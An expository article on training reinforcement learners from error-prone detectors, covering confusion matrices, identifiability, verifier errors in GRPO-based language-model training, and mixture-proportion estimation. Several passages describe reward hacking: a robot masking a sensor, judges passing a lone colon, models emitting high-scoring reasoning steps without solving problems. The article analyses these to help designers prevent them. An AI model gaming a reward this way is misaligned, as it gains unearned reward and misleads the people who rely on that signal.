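# Rewarding events that the learner can detect only with error

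## The event, the detector and the reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The usual theory assumes that the reward always arrives and is always correct. That assumption fails in many practical tasks, because the designer wants to reward an event in the world that the learner can detect only with error.

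The *event* is what the designer wants to reward. It either occurs or doesn't, whether or not anyone sees it. A *detector* is whatever reports whether the event occurred, such as a sensor, a classifier, a suite of software tests, a language model acting as judge, or a person. Its output is the *report*, which may be wrong.

Suppose a company trains a repair robot to seal gas leaks. After the robot applies sealant to a leaking pipe, a gas sensor beside the pipe reports "sealed" or "not sealed". The company wants to give the robot one unit of reward for every leak it actually seals. But the sensor reports "sealed" after 10% of failed repairs and "not sealed" after 20% of successful repairs, perhaps because gas lingers around the pipe.

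### The fact, the report and the probability

The leak in the pipe is either sealed (1) or not (0). The sensor also reports 1 or 0, and its report is usually correct. The probability that the leak is sealed, given the report, is a third quantity, which depends on both the sensor and how good the robot is at sealing leaks.

If half of 1,000 repairs work, the sensor reports "sealed" for 400 of the 500 good repairs and 50 of the 500 failures, so 400 of its 450 "sealed" reports are right, or 89%. If a robot early in training succeeds only one time in ten, the same sensor reports "sealed" for 80 of the 100 good repairs and 90 of the 900 failures, so only 80 of its 170 "sealed" reports are right, or 47%. The fact that the sensor passes 10% of failures therefore does not mean that a "sealed" report is 90% reliable.

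A 2×2 table called a confusion matrix describes the detector's behaviour. The *false-positive rate*, a, is the probability that the detector reports the event when it did not happen. The *false-negative rate*, b, is the probability that the detector fails to report the event when it did happen.

| | Report: "sealed" | Report: "not sealed" |
|---|---|---|
| Leak is sealed | 1 − b = 0.8 | b = 0.2 |
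| Leak is not sealed | a = 0.1 | 1 − a = 0.9 |

A detector's *discrimination*, J = 1 − a − b, summarizes the table in one number, which statisticians call Youden's index. For the leak sensor, J = 0.7, the difference between how often it reports "sealed" after a good repair (0.8) and after a failed one (0.1). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rate or Fate?* that J = 1 means the detector is perfect, J = 0 means its reports carry no information, and a negative J means its reports point the wrong way more often than chance would.

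J also relates the event to the average report. If the event is coded as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, and errors depend only on whether it happened, the expected report is a + J × event. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty reward checkers, centres on this formula. A robot that seals a share p of its leaks therefore gets "sealed" reports at a rate of 0.1 + 0.7p. If it improves from sealing 50% of leaks to 60%, the rate of "sealed" reports rises from 45% to 52%.

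J does not distinguish false acceptances from false rejections. The measurements that Gupta and Joshi collect include a comparison of two automatic checkers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives J = 0.896. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.5. A designer would want all four rates, because accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one can do quite different damage in training.

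### Errors that depend on the situation

Using a single a and a single b assumes that the errors are *class-conditional*, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the event happened. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes this model alongside related ones. The simplest, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced in 1988, flips every label with the same probability, below one half. The class-conditional model allows two rates and usually requires a + b < 1, so one rate may exceed one half if the other is small enough. In other models, the probability of an error varies from case to case.

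Errors of that last sort are *situation-dependent*, meaning that their probability also depends on the state, the action or the content of an answer. (The literature on noisy labels calls this instance-dependent noise.) For example, the leak sensor might pass 2% of failed repairs on straight pipe and 50% of failed repairs at joints, where it sits badly. If five in six failures happen on straight pipe, the average is a = 0.1, and a test that lumped all pipes together would not reveal the difference. But that average holds only for this mix of work. If the robot's failures all happened at joints, a would rise to 0.5 and J would fall to 0.3, even though the sensor had not changed.

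Training can itself produce that kind of move, because it changes behaviour in whatever direction brings more reward. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive *exploitable* when the policy can trigger it often enough to be reinforced for doing so. One of their examples is a language-model judge that approves an answer consisting of a single colon. A robot that learned to smear sealant over the sensor's intake would also be exploiting a false positive.

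### Policies, returns and beliefs

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning task is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the learner is in some state and takes an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the total reward over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

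When the detector can make mistakes, there are two expected rewards. The *intended objective* is the expected reward computed from the event itself. A *proxy objective* is the expected reward computed from something else, typically the detector's report. The company cares about the intended objective, but a robot whose reward comes from the sensor learns to increase the proxy objective.

In a *partially observable* process the learner does not see the full state, only observations that depend on it. Whether a pipe still leaks is one hidden part of the state. The learner can keep a *belief*, a probability distribution over what is true given everything observed so far. Suppose the robot's belief that a repair worked starts at 50%. A "sealed" report is eight times as likely after a good repair as after a failed one (0.8 against 0.1), so one such report raises the odds from 1:1 to 8:1, which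 is the 89% computed above. A second "sealed" report with an independent error raises them to 64:1, or 98%. If the same film of sealant would cause the same error both times, the second report adds nothing and the belief should stay at 89%.

In the standard partially observable model, the state is hidden but the learner still observes its reward, as Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. That model does not cover the whole difficulty here, because the reward itself is in doubt.

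### Identifiability, and who gets to see the truth

Can the learner, or its designer, work back from reports to events? The statistical term for this is *identifiability*. A quantity is identifiable if no two different values of it produce the same distribution of observations. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, write it for a model with parameters θ and observations X:

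p(X; θ) = p(X; θ′) ⟹ θ = θ′.

For the robot, θ consists of a, b and the share p of repairs that work, and X is the report on each repair. The chance of a "sealed" report is (1 − b)p + a(1 − p). If this chance is 45%, the explanation could be the sensor described above with a robot that seals half its leaks, a perfect sensor with a robot that seals 45%, or a poor sensor (a = 0.3, b = 0.1) with a robot that seals a quarter. More reports of the same kind make the estimate of 45% more precise but give no evidence about which explanation is correct.

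The same thing happens with a single case. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, consider a case that is labeled positive 70% of the time. Its true label may be certainly positive, with a 30% error rate, or it may be positive with probability 0.7, with a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of about 23%.

A designer seldom needs to know all of θ, and part of it can be identifiable even when the whole is not. For example, it may be enough to know which of two policies seals more leaks. Identifiability also depends heavily on whether and when anyone sees the event itself.

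In the worst case, nobody observes the event itself, and the learner gets only reports, both during training and afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this case, where the observed reward may differ from the true one in ways that depend on the state. It shows that the true reward cannot be learned without some assumption about how the two are related. Whatever the designer recovers in this setting therefore depends partly on assumptions, such as that a + b < 1 or that errors do not depend on the situation. It may be impossible to test these assumptions from the reports alone.

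The designer's task is much easier if the truth is available in training and missing only later. For example, the company might pressure-test every repair in a workshop before sending the robot out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this assumption in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. One of their examples is a mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite but receives the correct reward while it trains. The designer then doesn't need to reconstruct the reward from reports. The remaining problem is acting under uncertainty, since the repair robot in the field must decide from a doubtful report whether to apply a second coat.

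In tasks between these two, the truth is visible only sometimes. For example, an inspector might test pipes only on weekdays, or only when the robot asks. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a learner that can press a button to switch monitoring on, for a penalty. Its best policy in the end is to leave monitoring off, because the reward counts whether or not the learner sees it. Kazemipour and colleagues show that a learner can in principle find the best policy if every reward is visible under some circumstances. If even one reward is never visible, no method can guarantee finding the best policy, because the learner cannot tell the real task from others that differ only in that reward. This would happen if some pipes were behind a wall that no inspector opens. Kazemipour and colleagues' fallback is cautious. After enough attempts, the learner treats a reward it has never seen as having the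 worst possible value, even though it might have the best.

Their model assumes that the learner sees the true reward or nothing, whereas the leak sensor always gives a report, which is sometimes false. A company that also has an occasional inspector can *audit* the sensor by comparing its reports with the inspector's on the same repairs, and estimate a and b from the mismatches. The estimates are representative only if the inspected repairs are.

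### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

The same structure appears in the training of large language models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model answers a question and a program checks the answer, by comparing it with a reference or by running generated code against tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. The question is the state, the answer is the action, and the detector is called the *verifier*. Despite the term "verifiable", verifiers can make mistakes. For example, one that matches strings may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2".

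A common training algorithm for RLVR is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, first appeared in the DeepSeekMath work. For each question the model produces a group of G answers and the verifier scores them all. GRPO then gives each answer an *advantage*:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

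The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation also sets the strength of the whole update, which is greatest when the group splits evenly. When all the answers pass or all fail, their rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from the question. On a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

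The verifier's mistakes enter through the rewards, and the formula treats them the same as correct verdicts. If a question is so hard that all eight answers are wrong, a perfect verifier fails them all and the model learns nothing from it. With a = 0.1 and independent errors, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If exactly one passes, its advantage is +2.65, well above that of either correct answer in the earlier group. How much harm this does depends on whether the wrong answers that pass have anything in common that the model can repeat.

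### Two literatures and an order of work

Research on noisy labels and research on corrupted rewards developed separately. Work on noisy labels goes back to Angluin and Laird and concerns classifiers that learn from examples, some of them mislabelled. In reinforcement learning, Everitt and colleagues gave a formal model of corrupted rewards in 2017. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) connected the two fields by applying a correction for mislabelled examples to rewards. RLVR then made the question pressing, and by the autumn of 2026 Gupta and Joshi had surveyed 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, including the analysis by Rad and colleagues.

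The designer first decides whether the report can serve as the reward, errors included. Where that is doubtful, the designer checks whether the reports determine the event at all, and looks for a second objective that would fit them equally well. Reports from people need separate care, because a person may have seen only part of what happened. The designer then measures the error rates and corrects the reward for them, which takes extra work if the reward depends on several uncertain events in sequence. Training makes sense only after these steps. If the results still fit more than one objective, the designer has to collect evidence that would distinguish between them.

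## Deciding whether the report can serve as the reward

The simplest way to use a fallible report is to make it the reward. The company gives the robot one unit of reward for every "sealed" report, without correcting for errors. Sometimes this works as well as rewarding the event itself, even if nobody knows a or b. It can fail when repairs have costs, when the robot influences how many reports it collects, or when one reward combines reports from several detectors.

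### When reports rank policies correctly

If E is 1 for a sealed leak and 0 for an unsealed one, the formula for the expected report follows directly from the two error rates:

expected report = (1 − b)E + a(1 − E) = a + (1 − a − b)E = a + J × E.

Mathematicians call this kind of relation *affine*: one quantity equals a constant plus a fixed multiple of another. Over a whole shift, suppose a policy collects n paid reports, and k of them, on average, follow a sealed leak. Its expected reward is then

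a × n + J × k.

The company wants k to be large. If every policy collects the same number of reports, a × n is the same for all of them. If J is also positive and the robot receives no other rewards or penalties, the policy with the highest expected reward seals the most leaks. If rewards are discounted, the reports must also arrive at the same times under every policy. The values of a and b must also be the same for every policy, and they may not be if the errors depend on the situation.

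*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a general version of the condition on *n*. Adding an extra reward preserves the ranking of policies, whatever the original reward, if and only if every policy earns the same expected total from the extra reward. Here the extra reward is the *a* that comes with each report.

RLVR usually meets this condition, since each answer gets one verdict. Gupta and Joshi note that in GRPO, subtracting the group's mean reward removes *a* and leaves a signal proportional to *J*, although dividing by the standard deviation then rescales it.

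### What a correct ranking leaves unknown

Suppose robot A gets "sealed" reports on 45% of its repairs and robot B on 52%. The three sensors that could explain the 45% imply different success rates:

| Sensor | A seals | B seals | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 (J = 1) | 45% | 52% | 7 points |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.2 (J = 0.7) | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| a = 0.3, b = 0.1 (J = 0.6) | 25% | 37% | 12 points |

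B is better in every row, so a company that only has to choose between the robots doesn't need to know which row is true. But it can't tell its customers how many leaks B seals, or decide whether B is worth an extra 0.08 per repair, because B's lead is worth 0.07 in the top row and at least 0.10 in the others.

The same gap between level and ranking appeared in an experiment on code generation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on a weak set of software tests with training on a hardened set. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the difference in performance on held-out problems stayed within a margin fixed in advance. A designer who read the reward curve as a success rate would have overestimated the model's performance, even though the model learned about as much from the weak tests as from the hardened ones. The average also hid the fact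 that nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated on particular tasks.

An affine relation preserves the relative sizes of differences as well as order. If a third robot gets 59% "sealed" reports, its lead over B equals B's lead over A, whichever sensor is the true one. Relative sizes matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a robot can choose between a certain outcome worth 2 and an even chance of 3 or nothing, which is worth 1.5 on average. A distorted reward that assigns 10 instead of 3 keeps the three outcomes in the right order, but it makes the gamble look better, with an average of 5 against 2.

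Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that distortions of this kind can change which policy is best. A reward distorted in this way can still serve the weaker goal of improving on the starting policy. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, when a language model learns from preferences, a reward that keeps the available responses in the right order is enough for such an improvement, though it may not lead to the best policy.

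### Costs

Suppose a sealed leak is worth 1 and the repair uses sealant and time worth 0.75. A repair that is certain to work then has a net value of 0.25. If the robot is rewarded for reports instead, the repair raises its expected reward by only 0.7, from 0.1 to 0.8, for a net loss of 0.05. A robot trained on the reports would therefore learn to leave the leak alone. It would make the same mistake with any repair that uses sealant and time worth between 0.7 and 1, because the sensor's errors multiply the value of a sealed leak by J but don't reduce the value of the sealant and time.

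This assumes that the sensor reports even when the robot doesn't attempt a repair. If it reports only after an attempt, leaving the leak alone earns nothing and repairing it earns 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05, so repairing it is better than leaving it alone. But a sham repair that costs 0.02 and seals nothing earns 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08, which is more than the real repair earns.

If the sensor always reports and the designer knows J, the designer can correct the problem by multiplying the cost by J. The repair then costs 0.525 and gains 0.175, which is 0.7 times the true gain. Equivalently, the designer can leave the cost unchanged and use a corrected reward whose average equals the true reward.

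Penalties for badly formatted answers create the same mismatch in language-model training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs and used the share of unit tests passed as the reward. They flipped test results with probability p, so a = b = p, J = 1 − 2p, and the expected reward became p + (1 − 2p)r, where r is the correct reward. They left the reward of −0.25 for an answer without a proper code block unchanged.

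With accurate tests, a fully correct program earns 1 more than a fully wrong one, and a wrong program in a proper block earns 0.25 more than an answer without a block. At p = 0.3, the gap for correctness shrinks to 0.4 and the gap for formatting grows to 0.55, so formatting now affects the reward more than correctness does. Even so, when Plesner and colleagues flipped the results for whole groups of answers at this rate, Qwen3 8B scored only about 2 points below the clean baseline of 0.890, although their confidence intervals allow larger losses. This is likely because a model can write a proper code block and a correct program at the same time. The repair robot faces a trade-off, because it has to pay for sealant to seal the leak.

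### Tasks of different lengths

Now suppose the sensor reports at every step whether the robot has just sealed a leak, and the robot can end its shift at any time. A robot that seals ten leaks in ten steps and then stops earns 10 × 0.8 = 8. A robot that idles for 100 steps earns 100 × 0.1 = 10. If every shift lasted exactly 100 steps, the repairing robot would earn 8 from its repairs and 9 from the other 90 steps, for a total of 17, and would again be ahead.

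Researchers have seen this in imitation learning, where a classifier rewards the learner for behaving like an expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports tests in which learners whose reward was always positive kept every episode going until the time limit and failed the task. Always-negative rewards worked better when finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. When there were other ways, learners ended episodes sooner and succeeded less often.

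A designer who subtracts a constant from every report therefore has to choose it well. Subtracting a = 0.1 makes idling worth nothing. If the designer underestimates a as 0.05, 100 idle steps still yield a reward of 5. If the designer overestimates it as 0.15, they yield −5, and the robot has a reason to quit before it has finished. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that exposes biases toward stopping or continuing. In both tasks the learner can end the episode or carry on, but each step gives a reward of +1 in one and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in tendency to stop early does well on the negative version and badly on the positive one.

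Language models that are rewarded for each step of their reasoning face a related problem. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models with a *process reward model*, which scores every step of a solution. When the scores were added up, as is usual, a solution with more steps could earn a higher total. The models learned to produce high-scoring "thinking" steps without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost at once.

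Cheng and colleagues instead made the value of a solution depend on its lowest-scoring step, so extra steps could not raise it. This matched the performance of training on checked final answers with 30% of the training steps. It did not fully solve the problem, because they also observed models collecting reward with solutions of one step or none.

### Retests and retries

If the company counts a leak as sealed when it passes any of ten tests, an unsealed leak is counted as sealed with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, assuming independent errors. A sealed leak is almost certain to pass at least one test, so b is nearly zero, but J falls from 0.7 to 0.35.

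The damage is worse if the robot decides when to retest, because policies then face different error rates. A robot that seals nothing and tests each leak up to ten times is rewarded for 65% of them. A robot that tests once and seals half its leaks is rewarded for 45%, and it would have to seal 79% to exceed the first robot's reward.

Software teams can make this mistake without intending to cheat. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that teams reran only 3.2% of automated builds, in which a server compiles and tests a program, but 68% of the rerun builds changed their result. People probably rerun the builds they already distrust, so the rate for all builds is likely lower. Still, a pipeline that retries until it gets a pass accumulates programs that passed by luck. The book recommends recording every attempt, and retrying only when the program and the test are unchanged and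 something in the environment was at fault.

It is safer to fix the number of tests in advance and take the majority. With three independent tests, a falls to 0.028 and b to 0.104, which raises J to 0.87. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a counterexample in which 60% of wrong answers each pass a check three times out of four, and the rest pass one time in twenty. A single check passes 47% of wrong answers. The majority of a very large number of checks passes 60%, because every wrong answer that usually passes a single check always passes the majority. If 40% of all answers are correct and both procedures pass 90% of those, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 56% with a single check to 50% with the majority.

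Redoing the work until it passes improves the results only up to a limit. Suppose a robot seals a leak on one attempt in ten and keeps reapplying sealant until the sensor reports "sealed". Eventually every leak passes, and the share that are sealed rises from 10% to 47%. This is the same share as among leaks reported "sealed" after one attempt, and more attempts cannot raise it.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in code generation, using a benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set as the ground truth. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the larger set, so in many cases no number of retries let them match one attempt by a strong model. When they penalized each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and it could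 be zero for a weak model and a high penalty.

### Several events

Suppose the robot has time to repair only one of two leaks. Repairing the first is worth 1, and its sensor has J = 0.9. Repairing the second is worth 1.2, and its sensor has J = 0.7. When the reward is based on reports, the first repair adds 0.9 and the second adds 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, so the robot chooses the less valuable repair. In general, an event with value w counts as w × J, so the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if all the detectors have the same J or the designer adjusts for the differences.

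Many language-model rewards have this structure. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, such as "advises the patient to see a doctor", and a judging model decides whether an answer meets each one. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, a weak judge wrongly passed 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly failed 6.8%, which gives J = 0.83. For science criteria, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%, which gives J = 0.76. If one rubric gave both kinds equal weights, the medical criteria would count about 9% more than the science criteria.

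*RAR^2* (2026) proposes a filter for unreliable criteria. The judge assesses each of 16 answers several times on every criterion. If the verdicts differ between answers but agree when the judge repeats itself, the criterion probably measures something. The method estimates the correlation φ between repeated verdicts on the same answer. With K verdicts per answer, the share of variation in the average verdict that comes from stable differences between answers is

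Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ).

If φ = 0.2, this share is 0.2 for one verdict and 0.5 for four. The method keeps a criterion only if the share is probably at least 0.5. φ cannot be estimated from a single verdict per answer, however many answers there are.

On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal. Filtering them out raised average scores over five test sets by 3.1 points for a small model and 3.7 for a larger one. But a judge can make the same mistake every time. When the judge always chose its most probable output, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. The filter also leaves the weights of the remaining criteria unchanged, so the learner would still favor the leak with the better sensor.

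### Changes that leave the best policy or the ranking alone

Skalse and colleagues study the general problem of what can be learned about a reward function from data. They call the reward *partially identifiable* when several candidates fit even unlimited data. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the candidates lead to the same result. For example, we can choose between robots A and B despite the ambiguity, but we can't state their success rates.

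Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if one can be obtained from the other by combining three kinds of change.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. An imperfect detector with positive J does this when its report is the only reward.

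*Potential shaping* assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, the designer might add reward when the robot reaches a leak and subtract reward when it leaves. These terms cancel when summed into the return, except for −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can affect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proves the converse, that any change that adds the same constant to the return of every path from a given start is potential shaping.

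*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out that the potential must be zero in states that end the task, which explains the idle robot. With γ = 0.99, adding 0.1 to every step is potential shaping with Φ = −10 everywhere, which is harmless if the task never ends. If the robot can end its shift, the final state needs a potential of 0, so the formula adds 10 to the last step. This compensates the robot for the false positives it gives up by stopping. If the sensor just stops reporting, the robot loses those false positives without compensation.

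*S′-redistribution* applies when the reward depends on the next state, S′. It changes the rewards for different outcomes without changing the expected reward for each action in each state. If sealant works 80% of the time, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has the same expected value as a reward of 0.8 for every attempt.

Keeping only the best policy the same is easier, and permits many more changes. Skalse and colleagues describe them all. The designer picks any new value ψ(s) for each state and any new reward R such that, for every action,

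expected value of [R + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that were best before. The other actions can fall short by any amount, so the second-best policy may become the worst. That is harmless if training always finds the best policy. Real training often stops short of it, and a designer then needs the ranking of the imperfect policies to be right too.

### When the environment changes

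Scaling and potential shaping keep the ranking in any environment, but S′-redistribution is guaranteed to keep it only while the outcome probabilities stay the same. Suppose the robot can either apply sealant, which works 80% of the time, or fit a clamp, which earns a certain reward of 0.6. A reward of 1 per successful seal and a reward of 0.8 per attempt both favour sealant. In cold weather, the sealant works only 30% of the time. A robot rewarded for success should then switch to clamps, since 0.3 is less than 0.6, but one rewarded per attempt will keep applying sealant. The two schemes give the same average rewards in warm weather, so data showing only those averages could not have revealed which scheme was in use.

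Skalse and colleagues prove that when the outcome probabilities of an action change, two reward functions that were equivalent before can now give it rewards that differ by any amount. If the probabilities change for every action in every state, any policy can look optimal. The theorem covers rewards that depend on the next state, and it shows that such differences are possible, not that they are likely. Rewards for outcomes that never occur in training are equally unconstrained. For example, if a cover protects the sensor in the workshop, no data from there will show what the reward would be for smearing sealant over the sensor.

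### A checklist before paying for reports

- Estimate J early, on the learner's own work. Rad and colleagues warn that if J is zero or negative, more training won't help. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the error rates again at the end of training.
- Check whether some policies face different values of a and b, for example because they work at different joints.
- Give every policy the same number of paid reports, at the same times if rewards are discounted. If the learner can end or prolong the task, work out what it would earn by doing nothing.
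- List every cost, bonus and penalty that does not pass through the detector, and put it on the same scale as the report.
- Fix the number of tests per event in advance, and log every retry.
- For several events, compare w × J with w. If the order changes, adjust the weights or improve the weaker detector.
- Ask which outcomes will be more common after training than during it, and check that the reward is right for those too.

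## Checking whether the event can be recovered from reports alone

A designer who has to weigh a reward against the cost of a repair, or combine several sensors in one reward, needs to know the error rates. The designer can sometimes work these out from reports alone, depending on how many independent reports there are of each event and what the designer knows about particular cases.

One report per case is not enough to recover the event, as the 70% example of Liu and colleagues showed. The same reports could come from an event that always occurs, with both error rates at 0.3, or from an event of probability 0.7, with b = 0.1 and a = 0.233. Infinitely many other solutions exist, because the report rate gives one equation for three unknowns (a, b and the event's probability p). If J is positive, the chance of a positive report lies between a and 1 − b, so a can be at most 0.7 and b at most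 0.3, but p can be anything from 0 to 1.

### The swapped solution

Every solution also has a mirror image, obtained by swapping "sealed" and "not sealed" in the hidden fact while leaving the reports unchanged. The swap replaces p with 1 − p, a with 1 − b, and b with 1 − a, so J changes sign. For example, a robot that seals 30% of its leaks gets "sealed" reports 31% of the time from the usual sensor, and so does a robot that seals 70% of its leaks but has a misleading sensor with a = 0.8 and b = 0.9.

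Adding sensors doesn't show which version is correct, because the swap reverses all of them at once. Theorems in this field therefore guarantee a unique answer only "up to label permutation", and the designer has to choose between the two versions by assuming that J is positive. Knowing this for one detector is enough, because the sign of J for each of the others follows from whether it tends to agree or disagree with that detector. The assumption is safe for a gas sensor, but if it were wrong, the company would reward the robot for leaving leaks open.

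### Cases with a known outcome

Suppose the company mounts the sensor on a pipe that has never leaked, and the sensor reports "sealed" 80% of the time. Then b = 0.2. If the sensor reports "sealed" 10% of the time on a pipe with an open hole, then a = 0.1. Cases like these are called *anchor points*. If errors are class-conditional, one anchor point of each kind determines the error rates for every other pipe, and the share of sealed leaks in any group of repairs is (report rate − a) / J.

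Often nobody knows which cases are anchors. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) describes the usual way around this. The designer trains a model to predict how often each kind of case gets a positive report, then treats the cases with the most extreme predictions as anchors. The model has to be accurate, and the estimates are imprecise if there are few anchors.

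The method also gives wrong answers without warning if no case is certain. Suppose the easiest repairs work 90% of the time and the hardest 20%. Their report rates are 73% and 24%. A designer who treats these as anchors concludes that a = 0.24 and b = 0.27, so J = 0.49 instead of 0.7. These figures fit all the report rates perfectly, but they imply success rates of 100% and 0% instead of 90% and 20%.

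Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, relax the requirement for anchors when there are three or more classes. The possible report frequencies form a figure whose corners are the error rates for each class, and the method picks the smallest such figure that encloses the observed frequencies. With three classes the figure is a triangle, and observations spread widely enough inside it can determine it even if none lies at a corner. For a yes-or-no event, the figure is a line from a to 1 − b. The shortest line that covers the observations ends at the most extreme ones, so the method has no advantage over looking for anchors.

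### Mutual irreducibility

A somewhat weaker condition than anchor points is enough to recover the event from reports alone, even for a yes-or-no event. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, needed such a condition for a neutron detector that also responds to gamma rays. It is very hard to collect a pure sample of either particle, so some training examples always carry the wrong label.

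The company can sort the robot's repairs into two piles by whether the sensor reported "sealed" or "not sealed". Both piles mix good repairs with failed ones. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the piles determine the mixture under two conditions. The shares of wrongly sorted repairs in the two piles must add up to less than 1, which rules out the swapped solution. The good and failed repairs must also be *mutually irreducible*, meaning that neither group's distribution of features is a mixture that contains the other's. If some of the failed repairs looked exactly like a sample of good ones, nobody could tell them from good repairs that the sensor had wrongly reported as "not sealed".

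Suppose the company sorts 1,000 repairs by where they were made:

| | Straight pipe | Elbows | Valves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported "sealed" | 240 | 180 | 30 | 450 |
| Reported "not sealed" | 60 | 220 | 270 | 550 |

The next step is *mixture proportion estimation*, which estimates how much of one distribution could come from another. If F = (1 − κ)G + κH, and we have samples of F and H but not of G, then the largest possible κ is the smallest value of the ratio F/H over all kinds of case. If G is irreducible with respect to H, the true κ equals this largest value.

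The "sealed" pile has a ninth as many valves as the "not sealed" pile, so it can contain at most a ninth-size copy of that pile, or about 7 straight pipes, 24 elbows and 30 valves. Removing this copy leaves straight pipes and elbows in the ratio 60:40, the distribution of the good repairs. Removing the largest possible copy of the "sealed" pile from the "not sealed" pile leaves elbows and valves in the ratio 40:60, the distribution of the failures.

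All the straight pipes come from good repairs, and straight pipes make up 60% of good repairs, so the "sealed" pile contains 240 / 0.6 = 400 good repairs and 50 failures. The "not sealed" pile contains 100 good repairs and 450 failures. So a = 50/500 = 0.1 and b = 100/500 = 0.2.

Straight pipes and valves are anchor points in this example, since repairs to straight pipes always work and repairs to valves always fail. Mutual irreducibility requires only that some cases come as close to certainty as we like. Suppose the loudness of the hiss after a repair follows one bell curve for good repairs and another, of equal width, for failures. Every loudness is possible after either outcome, so no reading is an anchor point. The condition still holds, because readings further out come closer to identifying the outcome with certainty. If one curve is wider than the other, the condition fails, because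 the wider curve contains a small share of the narrower one. Blanchard and colleagues note that this share shrinks very fast as the curves move apart.

We can't tell from the data whether the condition holds. Any two piles with different distributions have exactly one mutually irreducible solution, and the procedure will find it whether or not it is true. This solution has the most sorting errors that the data allow. If 10% of straight-pipe repairs actually failed and 20% of valve repairs worked, the procedure would return the wrong answer from before, a = 0.24 and b = 0.27.

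Blanchard and colleagues also prove that the condition is necessary, in a limited sense. Suppose a procedure works for every pair of different piles, treats the two classes alike, and never makes its estimated error shares jump when the true ones change slightly. Suppose also that adding a little contamination to distributions it has accepted as pure doesn't change which distributions it recovers. Then the procedure must always choose the mutually irreducible solution. A designer who knows more can do without the condition, for example by assuming that both distributions are bell curves.

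### Three reports on the same event

A designer without anchor points can instead collect several reports on each event. Liu and colleagues build on a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s. The theorem requires the reports to be *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether the event happened, one detector's report doesn't help us predict another's.

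Write each detector's behaviour as a matrix with one row for each possible truth. The matrix's *Kruskal rank* is the largest number r such that every set of r rows is linearly independent. If the truth can take K values, each with positive probability, and there are n detectors, then all the error rates and probabilities are identifiable, up to relabelling, if

sum of the Kruskal ranks ≥ 2K + n − 1.

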